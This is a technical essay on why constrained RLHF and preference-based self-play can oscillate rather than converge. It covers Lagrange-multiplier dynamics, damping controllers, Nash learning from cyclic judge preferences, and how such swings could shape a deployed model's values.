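Let C be the policy's average harm score, d the limit and λ the multiplier. The policy's loss is

−helpfulness + β · KL + λ(C − d),

and the multiplier's loss is −λ(C − d). Descent on the second loss changes λ by η(C − d) at each step, and the algorithm resets λ to zero if it would become negative.

The policy minimizes λ(C − d) while the multiplier maximizes it, so the off-diagonal blocks of the Jacobian have opposite signs and the game has a rotational part. The multiplier's loss is linear in λ and has no curvature, so any damping has to come from the policy.

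A calculation for a simplified linear case shows how much damping is needed. Let x be the policy's distance from the best policy within the limit, and y the multiplier's distance from its value there. The losses are βx²/2 + rxy and −rxy, where β is the curvature from the KL penalty and r is the strength of the coupling between the players. The Jacobian has rows (β, r) and (−r, 0), so its eigenvalues μ solve

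μ² − βμ + r² = 0.

The eigenvalues are complex when r is greater than β/2, and training then oscillates. With β = 0.1 and r = 1, the coupling is 20 times that threshold. The eigenvalues are about 0.05 ± i, so in continuous time the players spiral inwards, and the swings shrink by 27 per cent with each rotation.

If the policy and the multiplier update simultaneously with step size η, they converge only when η is below β/r², which is 0.1 here. At the best step size, 0.05, their distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 0.125 per cent per step. If the policy updates first and the multiplier responds to the new policy, they converge at any step size below about 1.9. At η = 0.2, the swings grow by 1 per cent per step with simultaneous updates and shrink by 1 per cent per step with alternating updates.

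A slower multiplier can stop the oscillation but make the overshoot larger. Suppose training starts at x = 0 with the multiplier 1 unit too low. If x and the multiplier learn at the same speed, x overshoots to 0.93 and then oscillates. If the multiplier learns 400 times more slowly, x doesn't oscillate, but it climbs to 7.4 before returning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also warns that a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the policy violate its constraints.

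### Swings in training records

The clearest measurements come from *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, in which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trained simulated robots to reach goals while avoiding hazards. In most of the environments, the cost of hitting hazards overshot its limit or oscillated. For a four-legged robot with a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, and the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle. The multiplier lags by the same amount in the linear case, because it keeps rising until the cost has fallen back to its limit.

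When Stooke and colleagues raised the multiplier's learning rate, the swings in cost became smaller and shorter. The calculation also predicts that, with weak damping, a multiplier that learns 100 times as fast makes the swings about a tenth as large and a tenth as long. In the experiments, the swings disappeared at the highest learning rates, but the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

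Similar swings have appeared in language models. In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker to write varied prompts, treating attack success as a constraint instead of the main goal. The cost and its multiplier oscillated, with a slight delay between them. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) found training highly unstable for models that also take images, so they capped the multiplier to stabilize training. In their training curve, the multiplier reached the cap, oscillated along with reward and cost, and then fell to zero.

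Other runs show a single correction. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), a model with 14 billion parameters at first refused too many harmless requests. The multiplier on false refusals rose and corrected this over about 150 steps, and then the multipliers levelled off. The curves average three behaviours, which could hide swings. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the multiplier rose and then fell, but the run lasted only 20 steps, too few to show whether it would have risen again.

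### Controllers that damp the swings

In control engineering terms, the ordinary multiplier is an integral controller, which responds to the sum of all past errors. Stooke and colleagues added a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to recent increases in cost.

In the linear case, a proportional term of strength k raises the damping from β to β + kr². With k = 1, the damping rises from 0.1 to 1.1, and each swing shrinks to about 2 per cent of its size within one cycle, compared with 73 per cent without the term. Unlike a stronger KL penalty, the proportional term doesn't move the solution, because it is zero when the policy is exactly at the limit.

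In the robot experiments, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation while keeping rewards high over a wide range of learning rates. The derivative term prevented the initial overshoot.

Later work has extended this approach. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with a harder case, in which a neural network produces a separate multiplier for every situation. Such a network can make oscillation worse, because a high penalty near a hazard can spread to safe situations.

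Setting the multiplier to its best response would not help. Its loss is linear, so the best response is zero when the policy is below the limit and the largest allowed value when the policy is above it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) changes the multiplier's objective to avoid switching between these two values.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the second learner with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. Training then descends a single function, so it can't cycle. It can still bounce across the limit because the penalty's gradient switches on abruptly there.

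### Optimistic updates

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) places the main methods for language models in a common framework. Each method updates the policy for the current multiplier, then updates the multiplier. The methods differ in how fully they optimize the policy before updating the multiplier. *Safe RLHF* takes a few gradient steps, "multi-shot" methods train the policy almost to its optimum for each multiplier value, and "one-shot" methods use the closed-form optimum instead of training.

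If the policy is always at its optimum for the current λ, only the multiplier is still learning, and it descends a single function. Rotation is therefore a concern mainly for methods that take a few steps at a time. For these, Li and colleagues propose an optimistic method, which uses a prediction of each player's next move:

1. Predict the next policy by improving the current one against the previous prediction of the multiplier.
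2. Predict the next multiplier from the scores of the previous predicted policy.
3. Update the actual policy using the predicted multiplier.
4. Update the actual multiplier using the predicted policy's scores.

Each policy step also includes a penalty for moving far from the current policy, in addition to the KL penalty towards the reference model.

The last iterate provably converges to the constrained optimum, and the error is multiplied by at most a constant ρ < 1 at each step. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with some margin, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every possible response at least a fixed positive probability. It also assumes exact updates over all possible policies.

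The guarantee is weaker for neural networks because it includes an error term for imperfect updates, multiplied by up to 2/(1 − ρ). If ρ were 0.999, this factor would approach 2,000. The theorem guarantees that the policy ends up within some distance of the optimum, but not that it stops moving there. The error term also depends on the minimum probability of a response, which is extremely small for texts of ordinary length.

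### Does the argument apply to regularised training?

To motivate the method, Li and colleagues show that simultaneous updates fail in a larger version of the xy game, which has no curvature. They conclude that ordinary updates may also fail when a KL penalty gives the policy curvature. The example doesn't support this conclusion because it lacks the curvature that makes the linear case converge.

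Du and Hu (2018) had already proved a more general theorem in *Linear Convergence of the Primal-Dual Gradient Method for Convex-Concave Saddle Point Problems*. They showed that the last iterate of ordinary simultaneous updates converges at a steady rate even if only one player has curvature, provided that every change in the other player affects the first and the step sizes suit the problem. In the linear case, their formulas give a policy step of 10 and a multiplier step of 1/60. The distance then eventually shrinks by about 21 per cent per step, far faster than with any pair of equal simultaneous steps.

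Du and Hu's theorem shows that the lack of curvature in the multiplier's loss doesn't by itself prevent convergence. However, the theorem doesn't cover all of constrained training. It assumes bounded curvature, whereas the curvature of the KL penalty grows without limit as a response's probability approaches zero. It also omits the rule that keeps λ from going below zero.

Li and colleagues also ran a small test with a KL penalty, in which a policy chooses between two responses and may choose the more rewarding one at most 30 per cent of the time. With β = 0.05 and steps of 0.6, ordinary updates failed to converge, while the optimistic ones reached the optimum. Near that optimum, r² is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so simultaneous updates converge only if the multiplier step is below 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24. The test's step was two and a half times that limit. Alternating updates, which the common framework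 uses, would converge near the optimum with steps of up to about 4.

The language-model experiment has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 prompts, using the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF*. The optimistic method satisfied the safety constraint and scored higher than ordinary updates on both helpfulness and safety. But Li and colleagues deliberately chose steps large enough to make ordinary updates unstable. The policy's learning rate was five times the one Dai and colleagues used, and the multiplier's was 0.5, compared with their 0.01 to 0.04. The experiment shows that the optimistic method tolerates large steps better, but not that it improves on ordinary updates with well-chosen steps.

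The tested version is also simpler than the one in the theorem. It used ordinary updates for the policy and replaced only the multiplier's gradient gₜ with 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁. The sum of these corrected gradients equals the sum of all the original gradients so far, with the latest one counted a second time. This is proportional-integral control with equal weights, applied to the logarithm of the multiplier. A comparison with Stooke's controller would have shown whether the optimistic method adds anything.

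Ordinary updates could still fail in real training. The KL penalty always has positive curvature as a function of the response probabilities, but the policy's whole loss may curve downwards in some directions of the network's weight space. If this makes the net damping negative, even infinitely small steps spiral outwards.

Noise can also keep a damped system swinging. Adding random shocks to the policy in the linear case makes the variance of x settle at a level proportional to 1/β. With a KL penalty ten times weaker, the typical swing is about three times larger. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, trained a coding model to limit how many clarifying questions it asked, with only 32 episodes per round. They suggest that noise from such small batches destabilised the multiplier and contributed to the differences between their runs. With a budget of 0.5 questions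 per task, two runs differing only in random seed scored 68.3 and 71.9 per cent on the coding tests.

### When the multiplier has no effect

If the policy stays below the limit, the multiplier falls to zero and the second player no longer affects training. Rajput and Vogelstein also limited the average number of conversation turns to four. No batch averaged more than 3.33, so the multiplier for this limit stayed at zero throughout and could not cause rotation.

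An inactive constraint can become active again if the policy changes. Dai and colleagues' rule would then respond slowly, which gives the policy time to overshoot. The rule changes ln λ by αλ(C − d), so λ grows slowly when it is small. Suppose the harm score is 1 above the limit and α is 0.04, as in their later rounds. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 then takes about 225 updates, compared with 23 if each update simply added α(C − d).

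The multiplier λ can also change without affecting the policy. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a model that reads images and text, with limits of 10 per cent on both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. On harmful prompts, a response with harm probability p has the reward 1 − (1 + λ)p, but GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor 1 + λ. In three runs, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without making the model safer. The cancellation removes the rotation, but it also prevents the multiplier from controlling safety.

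Biased scores caused a different failure. Han's scorer overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so the model would have appeared to exceed the 10 per cent limit even if it had refused nothing. The refusal multiplier kept rising and pushed the model to comply, although an independent judge found that the model refused only about 2 per cent of harmless requests. When Han corrected the scores and used a form of GRPO that preserves the multiplier's effect, the model gave harmful answers to 4.8 per cent of test prompts, compared with 7.6 per cent without the correction.

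The harm multiplier appears to have been still falling at the end of one corrected run, although Han reports that it settled in these runs. In the last 20 of 80 steps, the judge labelled 3.2 per cent of training responses to harmful prompts as harmful. The corrected scores were within 3 points of the judge's rates, so the measured rate was at most about 6 per cent, well below the limit. Under Han's update rule, the multiplier should have been falling by about 0.02 or more per step. A longer run would show whether harm then rose again.

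### Stopping at different points in a swing

The multiplier can keep average safety on target even if the policy never converges. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) proves, without assuming convergence, that the average cost over N updates exceeds the limit by at most an amount proportional to 1/N, as long as the multiplier stays below its cap. A model that alternates between causing far more harm than the limit allows and far less could satisfy this guarantee, but a developer deploys only one checkpoint, which may be one that exceeds the limit.

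Suppose the intended model complies with 30 per cent of a set of borderline requests. The table shows the linear case for this example, with β = 0.1, r = 1 and alternating steps of 0.05. One unit of x stands for 25 percentage points of compliance. The correct multiplier is 1, but training starts it at 0.

| Stop after | Compliance with borderline requests | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 30% | 0.0 |
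| 30 steps | 53% | 0.9 |
| 63 steps | 30% | 1.9 |
| 93 steps | 10% | 1.1 |
| 126 steps | 30% | 0.3 |
| 156 steps | 47% | 0.9 |

A model from step 30 complies too often, and one from step 93 refuses too often. The models from steps 63 and 126 behave the same on these requests, but further training would make the first more cautious and the second more compliant. Developers can tell these two models apart by the multiplier, which is far above its correct value at step 63 and far below it at step 126. They can plot this single number throughout training, whereas the state of a learned attacker or debater is much harder to summarise.

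The multiplier is also much easier to average than the policy. Developers could take its mean over a full swing, freeze it there and keep training the policy, which would then descend a single loss. In the example, the average over the first 126 steps is about 0.996, and the policy would settle at about 31 per cent compliance. The average has to be accurate because the KL penalty is so weak that an error of 0.01 in the multiplier shifts compliance by 2.5 percentage points.

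## Preferences that form a cycle

Preferences form a cycle when judges prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A. If a developer trains a policy to win comparisons against its own responses, such preferences can cause training to go in circles, even though the judges never change and only one model learns.

### How a cycle arises

A majority can have cyclic preferences even if every judge has a consistent ranking. Suppose judge 1 ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, judge 2 ranks them B, C, A, and judge 3 ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A single judge can have cyclic preferences for the same reason if they compare each pair of responses on accuracy, brevity and tone, and choose whichever wins on two of the three.

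No single score can represent such a cycle, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B is 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the score. The log-odds of each preference are then the difference between two scores, so they must sum to zero around any loop. In the example, each preference has odds of two to one, so the log-odds sum to about 2.08. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50 per cent chance for every comparison.

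Training on that frozen score would not circle, because it still descends a single function, but the result would not reflect the judges' preferences among these three responses.

### A mix that no rival beats

Nash learning from human feedback uses the comparisons directly. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that judges prefer a response from policy π to one from a rival policy π′. The method looks for the π that maximizes this probability against the rival that is hardest for it to beat. This is a game in which one policy's gain is the other's loss, and at equilibrium π wins at least half its comparisons against any rival.

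In the example, a policy that always gave response A would lose two thirds of the time to one that always gave C. The equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time, so even if training reached it exactly, the model would answer the same prompt differently on different occasions.

Both sides have the same options, so one policy can play against itself. Sharing weights this way cancels none of the rotation, because the payoff matrix is antisymmetric, meaning A's gain against B equals B's loss against A. In attacker-defender training, by contrast, sharing weights between the two roles could cancel some or all of the rotation.

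### Rock-paper-scissors

In the simplest cyclic game, a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Under replicator dynamics, the share of each option grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. (Exponential weights in continuous time give the same equation.) If rock, scissors and paper have shares x₁, x₂ and x₃, the average payoff is zero and

dx₁/dt = x₁(x₂ − x₃), dx₂/dt = x₂(x₃ − x₁), dx₃/dt = x₃(x₁ − x₂).

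Near the uniform mix, each share is about 1/3, so small deviations change at a third of the rates in the payoff matrix. That matrix has eigenvalues 0 and ±i√3. The zero corresponds to changing the sum of the shares, which is fixed at 1. Dividing the other two by 3 gives ±0.577i, so the shares circle the uniform mix once every 10.9 units of time. Because these eigenvalues describe the movement itself, attraction requires their real parts to be negative, unlike those of the eigenvalues of J.

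Larger deviations don't die out either, because the game is harmonic and the product x₁x₂x₃ stays constant. A policy that starts with 50 per cent rock and 25 per cent each of paper and scissors keeps swinging between 50 and 19 per cent rock.

A KL penalty of weight τ towards the uniform mix subtracts τ ln(3xᵢ) from the payoff of option i. Near the uniform mix, the penalty pulls every deviation back at rate τ, and the eigenvalues become −τ ± 0.577i. With τ = 0.1, a small deviation shrinks to about a third of its size with each full rotation.

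The result depends on how strong the cycle is relative to the penalty. In Nash learning, the payoff is a probability of winning, and judges are rarely unanimous. The table shows how much of a small deviation remains after one turn when judges prefer each option to the next by the stated margin. β is the KL weight.

| Preference at each step of the cycle | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
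| 100 to 0 | 11% | 80% | 98% |
| 75 to 25 | 1.3% | 65% | 96% |
| 60 to 40 | Below 0.01% | 34% | 90% |

Weak preferences also rotate the policy more slowly. A turn takes 22 units of time in the first row and 109 in the last.

As in the xy game, the penalty moves the equilibrium unless the reference model already plays it. Suppose the reference plays 61 per cent rock, 33 per cent scissors and 6 per cent paper. With payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and τ = 0.1, training settles at about 40 per cent rock, 26 per cent scissors and 34 per cent paper. A rival that always played paper would gain an average of 0.14 points per game against this mix.

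### Looking ahead before each step

If training repeatedly replaces the policy with its own best response, then in rock-paper-scissors without a penalty the policy cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back forever. A strong KL penalty can stop this. With payoffs equal to the probability of winning and a uniform reference, each full best response multiplies a small deviation by about 0.29/β, so the policy converges only if β is above 0.29. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which applies Nash learning to image models, avoids jumping to the full best response by also penalising distance from the previous policy.

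*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) adds a look-ahead step, much like the optimistic updates for safety constraints. As with extrapolation in harmonic games, the policy makes a trial move and then updates from its original position. The trial move uses each response's win rate against the current policy, and the actual update uses its win rate against the trial policy. Both steps also pull the policy's logits a fraction ηβ of the way towards the reference model's logits, where η is the step size. The logits here are the log probabilities of responses, up to an additive constant.

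In the game from the first row of the table, with β = 0.01 and a step size of 1, an ordinary step increases a small deviation by 3 per cent, while an extragradient step reduces it by 5 per cent. At a step size of 0.1, both methods converge. The extragradient method then converges about 2.4 times as fast per step, but each step computes the win rates twice, so most of the advantage disappears.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. With exact updates, the bound on the KL divergence from that equilibrium is multiplied by 1 − ηβ at each step. With noisy updates, it shrinks at the same rate to a floor proportional to the noise variance divided by β. They also prove that the last iterate converges to an approximate equilibrium of the original game if β is small enough and the reference is uniform.

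The proof requires the step size η to be at most 1/(β + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible responses. With three responses and β = 0.01, this limit is about 0.14. In the same game, ordinary steps converge near the equilibrium for step sizes up to about 0.24, so they also converge there at every step size the theorem covers. For a language model, N is the number of texts it could write, which is so large that the guaranteed progress per step is practically zero.

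Zhou and colleagues trained a language model with 2 billion parameters for 10 epochs and used another model of the same size as the judge. EGPO won 77 per cent of comparisons with the reference model, while the best rival method won 73 per cent. EGPO also won 51 to 53 per cent of direct comparisons with magnetic preference optimisation, the closest rival.

The magnetic preference optimisation paper describes the judge's preferences as non-transitive, because its method did slightly worse against the reference than Nash-MD did, but beat Nash-MD directly. Both methods beat the reference, so these results don't form a cycle, and the published win rates put all six methods and the reference in one consistent order. The results are still hard to reconcile with a single Bradley-Terry score for each model.

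The experiment also did not test whether the last iterate converged. For each method, it used the two checkpoints that scored best against the reference. For EGPO, these came from epochs 5 and 8. The main comparison has no matches between checkpoints of the same run.

### A second, moving anchor

Proximal-point methods add a penalty for distance from a recent copy of the policy. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) combines this with a penalty for distance from the fixed reference model. The method trains the policy until it nearly reaches the equilibrium of the game with both penalties, then updates the copy and repeats.

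A moving reference did not damp the xy game when each player trained against a frozen opponent, but it does here because both players move during each round. If player 1 starts a round at x₀ and player 2 at y₀, they end at x = x₀ − sy and y = y₀ + sx, where s sets the length of the round and x and y on both sides are the positions at the end of the round. Each round therefore divides the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + s²).

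Tiapkin and colleagues first analysed plain self-play, in which the policy takes ordinary gradient steps against its current self. They proved that the last iterate converges if the KL penalty is strong enough for the way the network represents its policy. They don't know whether this condition is necessary or only a limitation of the proof. With the second anchor, the proof no longer needs this condition. Both proofs assume that the gradient is large whenever the policy is far from its best response, which may not be true for a language model.

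In a rock-paper-scissors test with β = 0.01, the amount by which a rival could beat the policy sometimes rose during training under all three methods tested. A temporary rise does not rule out convergence, but the paper presents it as the obstacle to proving convergence for plain self-play with a weak penalty. In a harder test with 100 possible responses and a small neural network, the look-ahead step alone did not stabilise training, and Nash Prox, the practical version of the paper's method, came closest to the equilibrium.

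Tiapkin and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter language model for about 2,500 updates. Nash Prox won 56 per cent of comparisons with plain self-play and 53 per cent with online direct preference optimisation, which assumes a single score. Online direct preference optimisation had diverged in the artificial cyclic game, but here it beat plain self-play in 53 per cent of comparisons. This suggests that cycles had little influence on the outcome, though the methods also used different learning rates.

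### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Preferences can contain both a ranking and a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, separate them by writing the log-odds of preferring y to y′ as

s(y, y′) = f(y) − f(y′) + c(y, y′).

Here f(y) is the average of s(y, y′) over all responses y′, and c is the remainder. The first two terms are the ranked part, and c is the cyclic part.

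Suppose the log-odds are 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1 for C over A. Each response's average log-odds f, counting its tie with itself as 0, is 1/3 for A, −1/3 for B and 0 for C. The ranked part therefore puts A first, C second and B last. The cyclic part has log-odds of 4/3 for A over B, B over C and C over A.

The split is unique if the distribution used for averaging is fixed and the cyclic part must average to zero for every response. Any two choices of f then differ only by a constant, which cancels in f(y) − f(y′). Huang and colleagues average over a uniform distribution. If A instead made up half of all responses, and B and C a quarter each, A and C would tie in the ranked part. So the same judgements can look more or less cyclic as the policy changes how often it gives each response.

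Huang and colleagues' preference model has a score r for the ranked part and a vector v for the cyclic part. The cyclic term is vᵀWv′, where W is an antisymmetric matrix. This term averages to zero for every response if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model, each vector had length 1 and the vectors averaged about (0.13, −0.51). The cyclic term therefore also contained some ranking information, as they acknowledge. Its size does not measure how cyclic the preferences were.

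On RewardBench 2, where a model must pick out good responses from several candidates, the combined model with 2 billion parameters averaged 57.6 per cent, compared with 55.9 per cent for an ordinary score and 56.4 per cent for the best vector-only model. With 8 billion parameters, the combined model led by 0.85 points. These gains are not evidence of cycles, because the benchmark checks answers against fixed labels. Huang and colleagues emphasise the category with several equally good answers, but the 8-billion-parameter model led there by only 74.5 to 73.5 per cent. Judging by these percentages, the category probably has 102 prompts, which would make the difference a single prompt.

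They then trained policies on these preferences over three rounds, gradually shifting weight from the ranked part to the cyclic part. In round t the ranked part had weight 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part 1 − 1/√t, so the cyclic weight was zero in the first round and only 0.42 in the third, when the ranked weight was 1.58. With the smaller preference model, this schedule raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 1.75 points over constant weights. The better result came from training that suppressed most of the rotating force. Their convergence theorem covers only the average policy.

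### How often judges really cycle

Whether this matters in practice depends on how often real judgements form cycles. Published rates for language-model judges range from 0 to 68 per cent, largely because the studies count different things.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had LLM judges compare three models' answers to the same instruction, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for 4.0 to 8.5 per cent of instructions, most often when the three models were similarly good. The figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo was 21 to 23 per cent, barely better than chance, since coin tosses would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time.

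For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found three-way preference cycles in 4.7 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure, 67.96 per cent non-transitivity for Qwen2.5-Max. It treats a pair as tied if the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, and then counts every answer in a group whose members connect to one another through wins and ties. If A beats B, and C ties with both, all three answers count even though the judge's only strict preference is for A over B, so the figure is not a rate of cycles.

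*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) separated true cycles from non-transitivity that involves ties. It tested six small judges on school texts and student essays, and counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order in which the two texts were shown. True cycles made up 0.0 per cent of triples for every judge on both datasets. Nearly all the non-transitivity involved two ties and one clear preference. This can be reasonable, because A and B may be too close to separate, and B and C too, while A is noticeably better than C. However, the judges rated readability or essay quality, where a single ranking is more natural than in open-ended conversation.

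### Noise, position bias and true cycles

Judges often favour a response because of its position in the pair. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4 per cent of pairs. Independent random errors alone could change the winner in at most 50 per cent, so position bias must have contributed. Xu and colleagues found that position bias affected more than 96 per cent of instructions when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were sometimes non-transitive even when swapping the order changed none of its choices, so position bias was not the only cause of non-transitivity.

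People are inconsistent too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which 10 people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. If every judgement has the same independent chance of error, this implies an error rate of 20 per cent. A person with a consistent underlying ranking would then appear to have cyclic preferences in 16 per cent of triples. Language-model judges make different errors, but 16 per cent is higher than most of the rates above. A study that asks about each pair only once or twice therefore can't establish that a cycle is real. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles as mostly noise and filters them out of training data, while accepting that judging on several criteria can produce genuine ones.

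Repeated comparisons give stronger evidence. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks, repeating every pair in both orders, with four wordings and random labels. They then tested a rule that preferences must obey if they come from a single ranking with independent noise. Under this rule, a model that prefers A to B 90 per cent of the time and B to C 80 per cent of the time must prefer A to C at least 90 per cent of the time.

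The models broke this rule more often than sampling noise could explain, even when the wording and order were fixed. Some violations were true cycles. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred the old woman over the athlete.

A model can also break the rule without a cycle, such as by preferring A to C only 70 per cent of the time in the example above. So the test rules out a single noisy ranking but doesn't show that cycles are common. The models also broke the rule when comparing the populations of cities, where a correct ranking exists, so conflicting values can't be the whole explanation.

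Chawla and colleagues argue that a model draws on several consistent rankings, like a group of voters. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. A mixture of rankings can produce a cycle in the majority choices, but does not have to. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom*, a 2025 paper on choices between gambles, tested whether Llama models' choices were consistent with majority transitivity and with a mixture of rankings. Only Llama 3 8B Instruct violated both at the same time.

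Chawla and colleagues estimate 2.6 rankings for human answers to the car dilemmas, which is unsurprising because the answers came from many people. Neither this figure nor the repeated comparisons above show how often human majorities form cycles over chatbot responses, which is what Nash learning is meant to handle. Checking one triple of responses to one prompt for a cycle would take about 600 judgements, because each of the three pairs needs about 200 to reliably distinguish a 60 per cent majority from an even split.

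### Which cycles could affect training

A cycle matters for training only if no other response beats all its members. Suppose judges prefer a fourth response, D, to each of A, B and C. Under replicator dynamics without a penalty, D's share rises steadily towards 100 per cent, and the cycle among the others disappears. Measuring how often randomly chosen responses form cycles could therefore overstate the problem.

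Non-transitivity could also become more common during training. As training removes weak responses, the remaining ones become more similar in quality, and GPT-4-Turbo was most often non-transitive when comparing similar responses. Judges are also least decisive in these comparisons. If the underlying preferences are close to even, the rotation is slow and a moderate KL penalty damps it well within one turn. But Tiapkin and colleagues got their best language-model results with a KL weight of 0.001, at which even a 60-to-40 cycle keeps 90 per cent of its size per turn.

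Such a cycle might not show up in the published win rates, which are averages over many prompts. A policy could circle at a different speed on each prompt, so that the swings cancel in the average.

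## What non-convergence would mean for a model's values

A disposition can be stable in three senses. It is settled if more of the same training no longer changes it. It is reproducible if repeating the training run with a new random seed produces the same disposition. It is durable if later training of another kind doesn't easily remove it. Convergence is directly relevant only to whether a disposition is settled.

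### Settled, reproducible and durable

Each property can hold without the other two. Suppose x measures some disposition and later fine-tuning can move x by at most 1.

With the loss (x² − 0.01)², gradient descent converges to x = 0.1 or x = −0.1, depending on which side of zero it starts. If x represents a disposition, training settles it, but another seed can give the opposite one, and later fine-tuning can easily reverse it.

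In the xy game with alternating steps of 0.1, every run that starts at x = 1, y = 0 and stops after 31 steps ends close to x = −1. The result is reproducible, but more steps would change it, and later fine-tuning could bring x back to zero.

If the xy game starts at a random point on a circle of radius 100, x keeps changing and differs from run to run. But a later change of 1 makes little difference at most points on the circle, so the disposition is usually durable.

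Convergence can help make a model's values reproducible if every run approaches the same equilibrium. It is little evidence that those values will last, because later training uses a different loss. A positive definite S pulls the parameters back toward the equilibrium only while the developer is still training on the losses used to compute S.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured how reproducible models' political opinions are. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently. They scored each model by the share of its answers that matched the Democratic majority, counting only answers that matched either party's majority. Across three random seeds, the typical standard deviation of this score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. The lowest and highest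 values both came from OLMo-2-7B, trained with different sequences of methods. Such comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes.

### When circling changes what a model favours

A model's weights can keep cycling during training while its behaviour stays the same. For example, in a two-layer linear network with two hidden neurons, training can rotate the first layer's outputs by any angle without changing the network's outputs, as long as the second layer undoes the rotation.

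A model's behaviour can also cycle while its values stay the same. For example, debaters may keep changing their arguments for the same answer, and a chat model's responses may get longer and then shorter again.

A model's values would cycle if training passed through policies that get similar scores but favour different things. Suppose users ask for help with legal but risky plans, and the model can simply help, warn against the plan, or set out both sides. Suppose also that judges prefer helping to setting out both sides, setting out both sides to warning, and warning to helping. These preferences are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a policy trained on them by self-play could keep swinging between simply helping 50 per cent of the time and 19 per cent of the time.

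The developer could not see this cycling in the win rate. The trained model always wins half its comparisons against itself. In this example, it also wins half its comparisons against a reference model that gives each of the three responses equally often, no matter what mix of responses the trained model gives. Yet at one point in the cycle the trained model mostly respects users' choices, and at another it mostly tries to protect users.

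A value is a tendency across many situations, so cycling during training would change a model's values only if its responses to many prompts shifted together rather than cancelling out on average. Shared weights could make the responses shift together, but nobody has measured how strongly. A KL penalty could also damp the cycling before it affected the model's values.

### What reaches a deployed model

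Rotation in training makes a model's values depend on when training stops. Suppose that during training, a model's rate of deferring to users swings sinusoidally by 15 percentage points either side of its midpoint. Half of the possible stopping times would leave the rate more than 70 per cent of the way from the midpoint to one of the extremes. Rotation can't make the values drift from one conversation to the next after deployment, because a deployed model's weights do not change.

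Comparing neighbouring checkpoints is a poor test for this. If a full cycle takes 10,000 steps, two checkpoints 100 steps apart differ by less than 1 percentage point, while two that are 5,000 steps apart can differ by 30. Choosing the checkpoint with the best benchmark score doesn't help either if the scores are nearly the same throughout the cycle. The developer would then be choosing which values to deploy based on small, unrelated differences in the scores.

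Rotation can continue across successive models if something carries over from one to the next, such as the weights, an opponent, a judge or training data. With the preferences in the example, if a developer trained each model to beat its predecessor, the series would cycle from always helping to always warning to always setting out both sides, and back again. This would happen even if every run converged fully and each model's disposition was settled. If the developer instead trained every model from the same starting point, with fixed data and frozen reward models, nothing would carry the cycle forward.

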